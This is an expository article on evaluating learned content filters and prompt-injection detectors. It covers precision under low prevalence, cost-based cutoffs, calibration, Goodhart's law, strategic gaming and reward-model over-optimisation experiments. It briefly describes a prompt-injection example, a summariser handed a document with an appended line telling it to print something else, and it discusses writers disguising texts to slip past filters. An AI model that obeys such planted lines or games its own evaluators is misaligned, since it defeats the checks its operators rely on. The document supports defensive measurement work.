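# Over-optimisation of learned content filters and the loss of precision

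## What a learned filter does and how its errors are counted

A learned content filter is a trained model that reads a text, scores it for harmful content or prompt injection, and flags it if the score reaches a set cutoff. Prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the system follow someone else's instructions. Social platforms run filters on posts, news sites on reader comments, and AI companies on user inputs and model outputs. All of these filters miss some harmful texts and flag some harmless ones. Attempts to reduce the misses usually add false alarms, and how many they add depends on how rare harmful texts are and which change is made to catch more of them.

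### From text to decision

The older documentation of Coral, a commenting system for news sites, describes a typical process. Coral sends each reader's comment to Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, and compares the estimate with a cutoff, 0.8 by default. Coral publishes the comment if it scores below the cutoff. If it scores above, the writer may revise it. If the new version still scores too high, Coral holds it for a human moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment.

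In other filters, the same comparison has different consequences. The model described in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide returns a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories and an overall flag. The developer then decides whether to hide the text, send it for review or act against the account. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that developers may need to recalibrate their own cutoffs when it upgrades the model, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in the new model.

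Prompt injection detectors often block queries without any review. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes them as classifiers that forward queries to a language model if they classify them as benign and block the rest with a refusal. Its running example is a summarising bot that receives the Declaration of Independence with an extra line at the end telling it to print something else. Flagging this query keeps the extra line from reaching the model, but if the detector wrongly flags an ordinary request for a summary, the user gets a refusal instead.

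A platform can also apply several cutoffs to one filter's scores. In Stanford's *Precision and Recall Exercise*, students pick a score above which a platform removes a post as hate speech, and a separate score above which it only makes the "report" button more prominent. The milder action does less damage when it is wrong, though moderators still lose time to accidental reports.

### Four counts and four measures

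To count a filter's errors, someone has to say which texts are truly harmful. That judgement, the gold label, comes from people or from a separate, stronger model, and it can be wrong or contested. Once it is in place, every text falls into one of four groups:

- true positives (TP), harmful texts that the filter flags
- false negatives (FN), harmful texts that it passes
- false positives (FP), harmless texts that it flags
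- true negatives (TN), harmless texts that it passes

Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The false-positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless texts that the filter flags. Prevalence, or the base rate, is (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN), the share of all incoming texts that are harmful, flagged or not.

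The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tie the errors to legal rights. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall separately, because each false positive interferes with someone's freedom of expression and each false negative leaves discriminatory content up. A single summary number would not show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

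Papers do not name these rates consistently. *TRACE*, a benchmark for safety filters (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), defines the false-negative rate as the share of unsafe texts that a filter passes, which equals one minus recall. Wei and colleagues use the same term for the share of violating posts among all posts that stay visible. For a simple keyword filter that they built, the first rate is about 67% and the second is 4.1%.

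### Precision when harm is rare

Write π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Out of N messages, πN are harmful and the filter flags RπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless and the filter flags F(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes the same relation as R / (R + F/r), where r is the ratio of harmful to harmless texts. Dividing by r gives the false-positive rate, F, more weight when harmful texts are rarer. With one harmful text for every 999 harmless ones, r is 1/999, so F is multiplied by 999.

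Suppose a filter reads one million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its operator then lowers the cutoff.

| | Original cutoff | Lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 98% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Harmful messages flagged | 900 | 980 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 20 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 3.2% |

At the original cutoff, about eleven flags in twelve are false, even though recall and the false-positive rate look respectable on their own at both settings. The lower cutoff catches 80 more harmful messages but adds 19,980 false alarms, roughly 250 for each extra case, compared with about 11 per case at the original cutoff. An operator who looks only at overall precision will underestimate how many false alarms the last few cases add, because the average still includes the 900 easy ones.

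Higher recall can do little to improve precision. Perfect recall at a false-positive rate of 1% would raise precision from 8.3% to only 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1%, with recall still at 90%, would raise it to 47%. As a rough rule, the false-positive rate must fall to about the prevalence before half the flags are correct. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this argument to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on software that detects intruders on computer networks, and complains that the field still has no clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be.

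Jacob and colleagues address this problem by fixing the false-positive rate first and then measuring recall. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their detector caught 65.3% of the attacks in their benchmark, while PromptGuard, an earlier detector, caught 9.4%. If those rates carried over to the million messages above, their detector would make 653 correct flags and 999 false ones, a precision of about 40%. PromptGuard's precision would be about 9%.

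One in a thousand is a rough guess at prevalence, which varies a great deal with the kind of harm and the place. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those are signs of distress, not attacks, but the arithmetic of detection is the same. OpenAI compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Facebook has reported hate speech in around 2 posts in 1,000 (cited by Wei and colleagues). The rate can be much higher in reader comments on news sites, and 5.9% of those in CivilComments, a public archive, are labelled toxic. Test sets have the highest rates, with unsafe prompts making up 57% of the benchmark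 of Wu and colleagues.

Putting these shares into the formula, with the two pairs of error rates unchanged, gives very different pictures of the same filter.

| Prevalence | Precision at R = 90%, F = 1% | Precision at R = 98%, F = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| 5.9% | 84.9% | 67.2% |
| 0.2% | 15.3% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

On a test set that is mostly harmful, the lower cutoff raises recall by 8 points and reduces precision by only 1.5. In traffic where harmful texts are rare, the same change cuts precision by more than half. The same arithmetic applies to real detectors. For one of them, *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates that precision falls from 0.893 to 0.070 as injections go from one text in ten to one in a thousand. The table simplifies by holding F constant. F is an average over whatever harmless texts arrive, and it rises when many of them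 share words or topics with harmful ones.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, shows little of this. In the example of one million messages, the filter is 99.0% accurate at the original cutoff and 97.0% accurate at the lower one. A filter that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate, even though it would miss every message it should flag.

Wei and colleagues built a keyword filter by training a simple model to predict toxicity and taking the ten words that counted most towards a toxic prediction. The filter removed every CivilComments entry that contained one of those words. Out of 1.7 million comments, about 100,000 of them toxic, it removed 57,000. Its precision was 58% and its recall only 33%, but its accuracy was nearly 95% because most comments were harmless and it left most comments alone. A platform could truthfully have reported that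 accuracy figure to a regulator.

### ROC and precision–recall curves

Recall, precision and the false-positive rate each describe a filter at one cutoff, so an evaluator calculates them at every possible cutoff and plots the results. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve has the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. Random scores give a straight diagonal line. The area under the curve, often written AUROC, is 0.5 for random scores and 1.0 for perfect ones, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A precision–recall curve has recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. Random flagging gives a precision equal to the prevalence, so the baseline for this curve is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.001 in the worked example.

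The ROC curve does not depend on prevalence, because recall is calculated only from the harmful texts and the false-positive rate only from the harmless ones. This makes the curve stable but easy to misread. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a classifier on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases, then on 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. At a cutoff that found half the positives, false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600 and precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, while the ROC curve stayed the same. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases are attacks.

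The precision–recall curve does show the damage, but only for the prevalence of the test set. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) argues that the curve misrepresents the traffic the filter will handle if the experimenters chose that prevalence themselves. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists areas under the precision–recall curve from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but a developer cannot turn either number into expected precision without knowing how common each category was in the test.

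An operator can predict precision from a test's recall and false-positive rate, together with a realistic estimate of prevalence, provided that the texts within each class resemble those in the test. Williams took a classifier's results on a balanced test set of 10,000 cases and used the formula above to rescale the precision at each level of recall. The result closely matched the curve he measured with ten times as many negatives as positives. An operator also has to choose the cutoff in advance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares injection detectors at a false-positive rate of 1% and acknowledges that choosing the cutoff on the same benign texts used for the evaluation therefore makes the detectors look better than they are.

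### Three kinds of pressure

Lowering the cutoff doesn't change any scores. It moves the filter along a fixed curve to a point with more recall and more false positives, as in the worked example. Precision normally falls, because the newly flagged texts have lower scores and a smaller share of them are harmful. But *Predicting and Validating Protein Interactions Using Network Structure*, a biology study, notes that a precision–recall curve can also rise, a sign that the ranking puts many negatives at the top.

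Training or tuning the filter for recall changes its scores and so gives it a new precision–recall curve, which may be better or worse than the old one. In an earlier version of its model, OpenAI raised the average area under this curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 by adding 69,000 synthetic examples. With a gain like that, recall and precision can improve together. But Williams notes that changing the share of harmful examples in the training data should not, by itself, change the test curves. A classifier's log-odds that a text is harmful are the sum of two terms. The first is the log of how much more probable the text is among harmful texts than among harmless ones, and the second is the log of the ratio of harmful to harmless examples in training. Adding more harmful examples of the same kind raises only the second term, by the same amount for every text, so the ranking doesn't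 change and the effect is the same as lowering the cutoff. The curve changes only if the first term does, for instance when the new examples show an attack that the model had not learned to recognise. A report of higher recall after retraining is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives precision at equal recall.

Optimising text against the filter's score changes the texts that arrive but not the model or the cutoff. A commenter on a site that runs Coral can do this by hand, because the system invites a revision and posts the new version if it scores below the cutoff, whether the writer has removed the insult or just disguised it. Software can do the same over thousands of attempts. Recall and the false-positive rate are averages over the texts that arrive, so the curve changes when those texts change. If disguise halved recall in the worked example, from 90% to 45%, and harmless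 messages stayed the same, the filter would make 450 correct flags and still 9,990 false ones, and precision would fall from 8.3% to 4.3%. Optimising for high scores instead can fill a collection of supposed attacks with texts that contain alarming words but no attack.

The filter's score is a proxy score, an imperfect substitute for the gold label that is easier to obtain. Mild optimisation often improves both the proxy score and the gold measure. For example, a generator that draws several answers and keeps the one the filter rates best (best-of-n sampling) may well produce less harmful text. As optimisation increases, more of the gain comes from peculiarities of the score. Over-optimisation begins where the gold measure stops improving and starts to fall while the proxy score continues to improve. An over-optimisation curve plots both against the amount of optimisation, which experimenters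 often express as KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised texts have moved from the original distribution. Lowering the filter's cutoff is not over-optimisation, since it improves no score and reduces precision only because the filter flags more texts. Retraining can be over-optimisation if recall on a fixed set of known attacks keeps rising while the filter's judgements on new texts get worse.

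## What theory predicts when a score or cutoff is pushed

### Why a lower cutoff usually lowers precision

Precision is the average chance that a text at or above the cutoff is harmful, given its score. Lowering the cutoff adds texts to this average. In the example of one million messages, only 0.4% of the added texts were harmful, so precision fell from 8.3% to 3.2%.

If a higher score always means a higher chance of harm, lowering the cutoff can never raise the average chance of harm among flagged texts, because every newly flagged text scores below every text already flagged. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that this condition holds exactly when the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. The slope of the curve at any cutoff is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score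 is among harmful texts than among harmless ones. Lowering the cutoff moves the filter to the right along the curve, so on a concave curve each step gains no more recall per false positive than the one before.

Curves drawn from real samples usually break this rule somewhere. Gneiting and Vogel give a toy dataset of six positive and six negative cases spread over seven scores. As the cutoff comes down one score at a time, precision goes 100%, 100%, 80%, 62.5%, 50%, 54.5%, 50%. The rise from 50% to 54.5% comes from a single positive case with the second-lowest score. A standard repair pools neighbouring scores until the chance of a positive never falls as the score rises. Here it merges the second-, third- and fourth-lowest scores and gives all six cases in that group a one-in-three chance of being positive. Precision then falls at every step after the first two, but the operator can no longer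 flag some of those six cases and pass the others.

One odd case in twelve may be luck, but other failures remain however large the sample. If harmful and harmless scores each follow a normal distribution, the ROC curve is concave only when both have the same spread. If the harmless scores are more spread out, some of them land above nearly all the harmful ones, and the very highest scores are mostly false alarms. This could happen when a filter that reacts to violent words scores news reports about violence. If the harmful scores are more spread out, the lowest-scoring texts are more often harmful than those just above them, as might happen when some attackers disguise their texts well. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that as the cutoff rises towards the top of the scale, precision depends only on the ratio of harmful to harmless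 texts in the extreme tail. A filter's highest scores therefore need not be its most reliable.

Precision can still fall steadily as the cutoff is lowered, even if the chance of harm dips in a few places as the score rises. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), a study of firms that screen job applicants, gives a weaker sufficient condition. At every cutoff, the cases above it must be at least as likely to be positive, on average, as the cases exactly on it. To check this for a filter, an operator needs gold labels for texts scoring just below the current cutoff, which an operator who reviews only flagged texts does not have.

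### The cutoff that costs least

A fall in precision does not by itself make a lower cutoff a mistake. Suppose that each missed harmful text costs C_FN and each false alarm costs C_FP. Suppose also that the score is calibrated, so that 2% of the texts scoring 0.02 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. If a text has a chance p of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP and passing it has an expected cost of pC_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when (1 − p)C_FP ≤ pC_FN, which rearranges to

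p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives the rule this way and credits it to Elkan, whose *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* is the usual reference. The cutoff depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the cutoff is one half. If a missed case is 50 times as bad, the cutoff is 1/51, just under 2%. A text at that cutoff is 98% likely to be harmless, but flagging it is still reasonable because one catch justifies 50 false alarms.

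This is the strongest argument for accepting low precision, and in the example of one million messages it justifies using the filter but not lowering the cutoff. If one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, then having no filter, which misses all 1,000 harmful messages, is as bad as 50,000 false alarms. The original cutoff produces 9,990 false alarms and 100 misses, equivalent to 14,990 false alarms. The lower cutoff produces 29,970 false alarms and 20 misses, equivalent to 30,970, or about twice as many. Overall precision at the lower cutoff is still above the required 2%, but that requirement applies to the extra messages it flags, which had only a 0.4% chance of being harmful. Lowering the cutoff would be worthwhile only if a miss were worse than about 250 false alarms.

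The rule adds the two costs together as though the same party bore both. A platform may count only the minute of a moderator's time that a false alarm takes, and leave out the larger loss to the writer whose post is removed. If the moderator's minute costs 1, the writer's loss is 9 and a miss costs 50, then including the writer's loss raises the cost of a false alarm from 1 to 10 and the cutoff from 2% to 17%. Costs also vary from text to text, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that each record can have its own cutoff.

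The right cutoff also depends on the action. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audits models that either act automatically or send an item for review. If a wrong automatic action is ten times as bad as sending an item for review, the model should act automatically only when it is at least 90% sure. So a platform could send a post to a moderator at a 2% chance of harm, but delete it without review only at 90%.

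Arguments for very low cutoffs often assume that false alarms do little harm. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, make this argument for driver warnings and warehouse robots, where an unnecessary alert may be only an inconvenience and a missed one can be catastrophic. Their method uses a few dozen known unsafe cases to set the cutoff so that at most a chosen share of future unsafe cases, say 5%, pass without an alert. The guarantee holds for any score, however bad, and a system that always gives an alert would meet it trivially, so an operator can guarantee high recall without having a good filter. In their experiments, a worse score raised the false-positive rate but did not change the miss rate.

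The guarantee also assumes that new unsafe cases resemble the known ones, which fails when attackers change their texts in response to the filter. A wrongly blocked message can also do more harm than an unnecessary beep in a car, because the user may not get the help they asked for.

### When the score is not a probability

The cost rule also needs a calibrated score. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that without one, the operator has to recalibrate the scores or use labelled data to find the cutoff with the lowest cost.

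Many filters are poorly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine filters built on language models against twelve benchmarks. They grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The best filter for user prompts had an average gap of 14.4%, and the best for model responses had one of 11.4%. A gap above 10% usually counts as poor. Much of the gap came from overconfidence. On prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, WildGuard, one of the nine, scored 92.8% on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, yet had a calibration gap of 34.9%. Although it classified those prompts well, its scores were too far from true probabilities to use in the cost formula. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services because those services' scores cannot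 simply be read as probabilities.

Overconfidence is especially damaging when the cutoff is low. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical-screening example in which a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the cutoff is one third. One group of patients has a true risk of 40%. A calibrated model flags them, which reduces the expected loss by 17.4% compared with a cutoff of one half. An overconfident model that triples the log-odds estimates their risk at 22.9% and doesn't flag them, so the whole reduction is lost. The same distortion would be far worse at a cutoff of 1/51, where the filter would pass every text with a true chance of harm between 2% and 21%.

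A change in prevalence can have the opposite effect. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes a simple correction for this when scores are calibrated. Suppose a filter is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, then used where one text in 1,000 is harmful. Its scores now overstate the odds of harm by a factor of 999. To flag texts with a true chance of harm of at least 1/51, the operator must set the cutoff on the filter's own scale at about 0.95. A text with a raw score of 1/51 would have a true chance of about one in 50,000. The correction works only if the proportions of the two classes change while the texts within each class stay the same.

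Choosing the cutoff with the lowest cost on labelled data avoids these calculations, but it becomes unreliable when one error has a much higher cost than the other. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, at a cost ratio of 10 to 1, the theoretical cutoff for one model had a cost of 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 for a cutoff fitted to the data. At 100 to 1, for another model, the fitted cutoff had a cost of 0.90 per item on new data, compared with 0.59 for the theoretical one, because the fit depended on a handful of errors. Recalibration may not help either. Temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's scores by one factor, raised the cost from 0.83 to 1.01 in one case at that ratio, although the difference was due to five errors against one among 1,000 items. Operators have the least data for checking a cutoff at the cost ratios that would justify very low precision.

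### Selecting on a noisy score

Best-of-n sampling and similar kinds of optimisation select texts by their scores. A text's score is S = H + E, where H is true harm and E is error. A high-scoring text is probably more harmful than average, but its error is probably also larger than average, because both harm and error raise the score.

Suppose that H and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. The expected harm at a given score then lies on a straight line through zero, with a slope equal to the covariance of H and S divided by the variance of S. Because E is independent of H, that covariance is just Var(H), and the variance of S is Var(H) + Var(E). So

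expected harm at score s = s × Var(H) / (Var(H) + Var(E)).

The rest of the score is error. Its share is Var(E) / (Var(H) + Var(E)), which equals one minus the squared correlation between score and harm. At a correlation of 0.9, 19% of a high score is error on average, and at 0.7 it is 51%. This share is the same at every score, so a higher cutoff still selects texts that are more harmful on average. The same share applies when a generator looks for low scores. At a correlation of 0.7, a draft that scores 4 points below average is only about 2 points less harmful than average.

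Error is often not independent of harm, because a filter may make its largest errors on particular kinds of text, such as harmless discussions of violence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. If a is the variance of H, b the variance of E and c their covariance, the slope becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). As long as harm varies more than error, the slope stays positive and selection still works. Otherwise it can turn negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, and higher scores mean less harm. This could happen with a filter that greatly overrated harmless texts and underrated harmful ones.

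Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the favourable normal case "benign" because harm keeps rising with the score, even though the correlation between them among the top-scoring texts shrinks to zero. A researcher who finds no correlation among the top 1% of texts therefore cannot conclude that selection has stopped working. The average harm in that group is a better test.

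### When the highest scores are mostly error

Very large errors are rare under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the effect of pushing a score or cutoff depends heavily on how rare such errors are. They let the true goal take any value between 0 and 1, but the mechanism is easier to see with two values, H = 0 for a harmless text and H = 1 for a harmful one. To reach a cutoff m, a harmless text needs an error of at least m, while a harmful one needs an error of at least m − 1. The ratio of recall to the false-positive rate is therefore the chance of an error of at least m − 1 divided by the chance of an error of at least m. The table uses the precision formula to convert this ratio into a precision for three kinds of error, at a prevalence of 0.1%.

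| Cutoff | Normal error (standard deviation 1/3) | Exponential error (mean 0.2) | Power-law error (exponent 3.5, minimum 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 63% | 12.9% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 12.9% | 0.6% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 12.9% | 0.1% |

A harmful text needs one point less error than a harmless one to reach the cutoff. With normal error, the error a harmless text needs quickly becomes far rarer than the error a harmful text needs as the cutoff rises, and precision approaches 100%. With exponential error, the one-point difference multiplies a harmful text's chances by the same factor at every cutoff, so raising the cutoff doesn't improve precision. Power-law error has a much heavier tail. An error of 10 is almost as common as an error of 9, so the one-point difference hardly matters at high cutoffs, and raising the cutoff further lowers precision towards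 the prevalence.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same pattern in their own version. As selection tightens, the average value of the goal rises and then levels off if the error is exponential, but with power-law error it rises and then falls sharply, back to its value with no selection. When errors have heavy tails, they estimate that selecting fewer than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive even at a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

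They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose test score underestimated how addictive users would find its content. The test score and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version with the best test score scored 986 on the true goal, while the version that did best on the true goal scored 56,539. They do not offer this simple simulation as strong evidence that the law applies in practice.

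The weight of the error's tail does not determine the outcome by itself. If the errors have a heavy tail but true harm has an even heavier one, the highest scores belong mostly to truly harmful texts and the score remains an excellent guide. Dependence between harm and error can make the outcome much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors are largest where the goal is lowest, and selecting for high scores drives the goal down without limit. In a related case from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

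*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that using a KL divergence penalty to keep optimised texts close to the original distribution does not guarantee an improvement in true quality. If the proxy's errors have heavy tails, a text generator can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score under such a penalty while its true quality stays near the starting level. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, the penalised optimum has higher true quality than the starting point, and the improvement can be made arbitrarily large.

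An operator cannot determine from these results which case applies to a given filter. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that for general-purpose AI the harmful outcome is plausibly the default. The first claim applies fairly well to filters, since ordinary texts seldom reach the extreme scores where the tail matters. The second is stronger than the theorems support, because under light tails they predict good outcomes. Most filters also report scores between 0 and 1, so any heavy tail has to be on an underlying scale such as log-odds. An experimenter can avoid this problem by measuring the share of harmful texts in smaller and smaller top-scoring groups, since that share depends only on how the filter ranks the texts.

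### When people adapt to the rule

Selection of this kind picks from texts that already exist, whereas a spammer can write new ones to suit the filter. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. "Contestant" sees the rule and may change their features, at a known cost, to win acceptance. Jury scores a point for each decision that matches the person's merits before any change. In one example, a school admits pupils partly on the number of books at home, and parents can buy more books. The school does best by anticipating this and requiring more books from everyone.

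Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the new state and a value for the old one. For general cost functions, finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable. They also tested the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost function roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message, for instance by removing the malware link that was its purpose. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost function was somewhat wrong.

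Suppose that a platform uses a content filter and publishes a text only if it looks at least 50% likely to be harmless. Publication is worth 1 to the writer, and making the text look 10 percentage points safer takes rewording effort equivalent to 0.5. A gain of up to 20 points is then worth the effort, so texts that started at 30% get published. If the platform raises the bar to 70%, only texts that started at 50% or more can reach it, so the platform again publishes only the texts it wanted to. Raising the bar is the same as lowering the filter's cutoff for flagging from a 50% chance of harm to 30%.

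But the writer of a harmless text that started at 60% could previously publish it at no cost and now has to spend 0.5 on rewording. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) measure such costs as the social burden, which is the expected minimum cost of being accepted for people who deserve it, whether or not they choose to bear it. They prove that as an institution raises its bar, its accuracy after gaming rises to a peak and then falls, while the social burden never falls. Any rule that is more accurate than the one the institution would use without gaming also imposes a greater burden. Bars above the peak are worse for everyone, so the choice is between the peak and the bar the institution would use without gaming. Milli and colleagues expect institutions that take the burden into account to usually settle between the two.

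The burden can also fall unevenly. If deserving members of one group tend to look less deserving to the classifier, or need more effort to change how they look to it, then raising the cutoff widens the gap in burden between the groups. The first case also requires a mild condition on how the effort of changing grows. Milli and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 credit scores from the United States. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so in the study's model a higher cutoff put a larger extra burden on Black borrowers. For a filter, the disadvantaged group might be people who write in a dialect that it often mistakes for abuse.

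The theorem concerns accuracy and the burden of adapting, so it does not directly predict a fall in precision. In the model, harmless writers reword their texts unless the effort is too great, and in the example above none of the texts that started at 50% or more ends up blocked. Milli and colleagues doubt that real people respond so perfectly. Most writers, unlike spammers, have no reason to study a filter. If only the spammers adapt, the higher bar blocks harmless texts that started between 50% and 70%, so their writers face false positives instead of the burden of rewording. The theorem also starts from a bar of 50%, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A platform that considers one miss as bad as 50 false alarms would start from a much stricter bar, with many more harmless texts already below it.

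Both models assume that the institution knows what it costs people to adapt. For any error in the assumed costs, however small, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, construct a population in which a classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs may do no better than chance under the true ones. That is a worst case, and the spam experiment suggests that moderate errors can be tolerable in practice. They propose choosing the classifier that does best under the least favourable costs in a plausible range. For text that range is wide, because rewriting a message by hand takes far more effort than rewriting it with a program.

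## Over-optimisation curves from proxy and gold experiments

Experimenters have to optimise against a particular proxy score to find out when it starts to fail, because theory does not predict this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the method that later work builds on. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers already knew that optimising too hard against a reward model makes answers worse, but plotting each point on a curve of this effect takes many human judgements, and nobody had paid for enough of them to measure it carefully. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a second, larger model.

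### The 2022 design

The experiment has four steps.

1. A text generator from the GPT-3 family writes pairs of answers to the same prompts. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters scores both answers, and the experimenters record the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and held back a tenth for testing.
2. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from the comparisons to predict which answer the gold model prefers.
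3. The experimenters optimise text against one proxy. They use either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the generator so that its answers earn higher proxy scores.
4. The gold model scores the optimised answers, and the experimenters plot the proxy and gold scores against the amount of optimisation.

Both scores are shifted so that the unoptimised generator averages zero, and the gold scores are scaled to a variance of one. A gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the unoptimised generator's average.

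The horizontal axis shows d, the square root of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues take the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. KL divergence is the average, over texts the optimised generator writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable optimisation has made each text. For best-of-n, they use the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

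One prompt in their data is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Curves for single prompts vary erratically like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

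### The fitted curves and where they peak

Gao and colleagues found that two formulas describe the average gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain per unit of distance and β controls how quickly the gain wears off. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the peak heights.

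| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that expression is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, where KL is 4 and n is about 150. The gain disappears at d = 4, where KL is 16 and n is about 24 million. Because distance grows so slowly with n, an experimenter could increase n far past the peak before the output became worse than with no selection.

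Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula predicted the gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from small distances to larger ones, but its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near that point. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

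If gold scores and the proxy's errors were normal and independent, the gold score would still rise, only more slowly, so a fall shows that at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that have become unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained only on comparisons in which the longer answer won may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

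### What changed the height of the peak

The gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxies because β fell as the number of proxy parameters grew. Both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of that number, but under reinforcement learning the same α fit every proxy size and only β changed.

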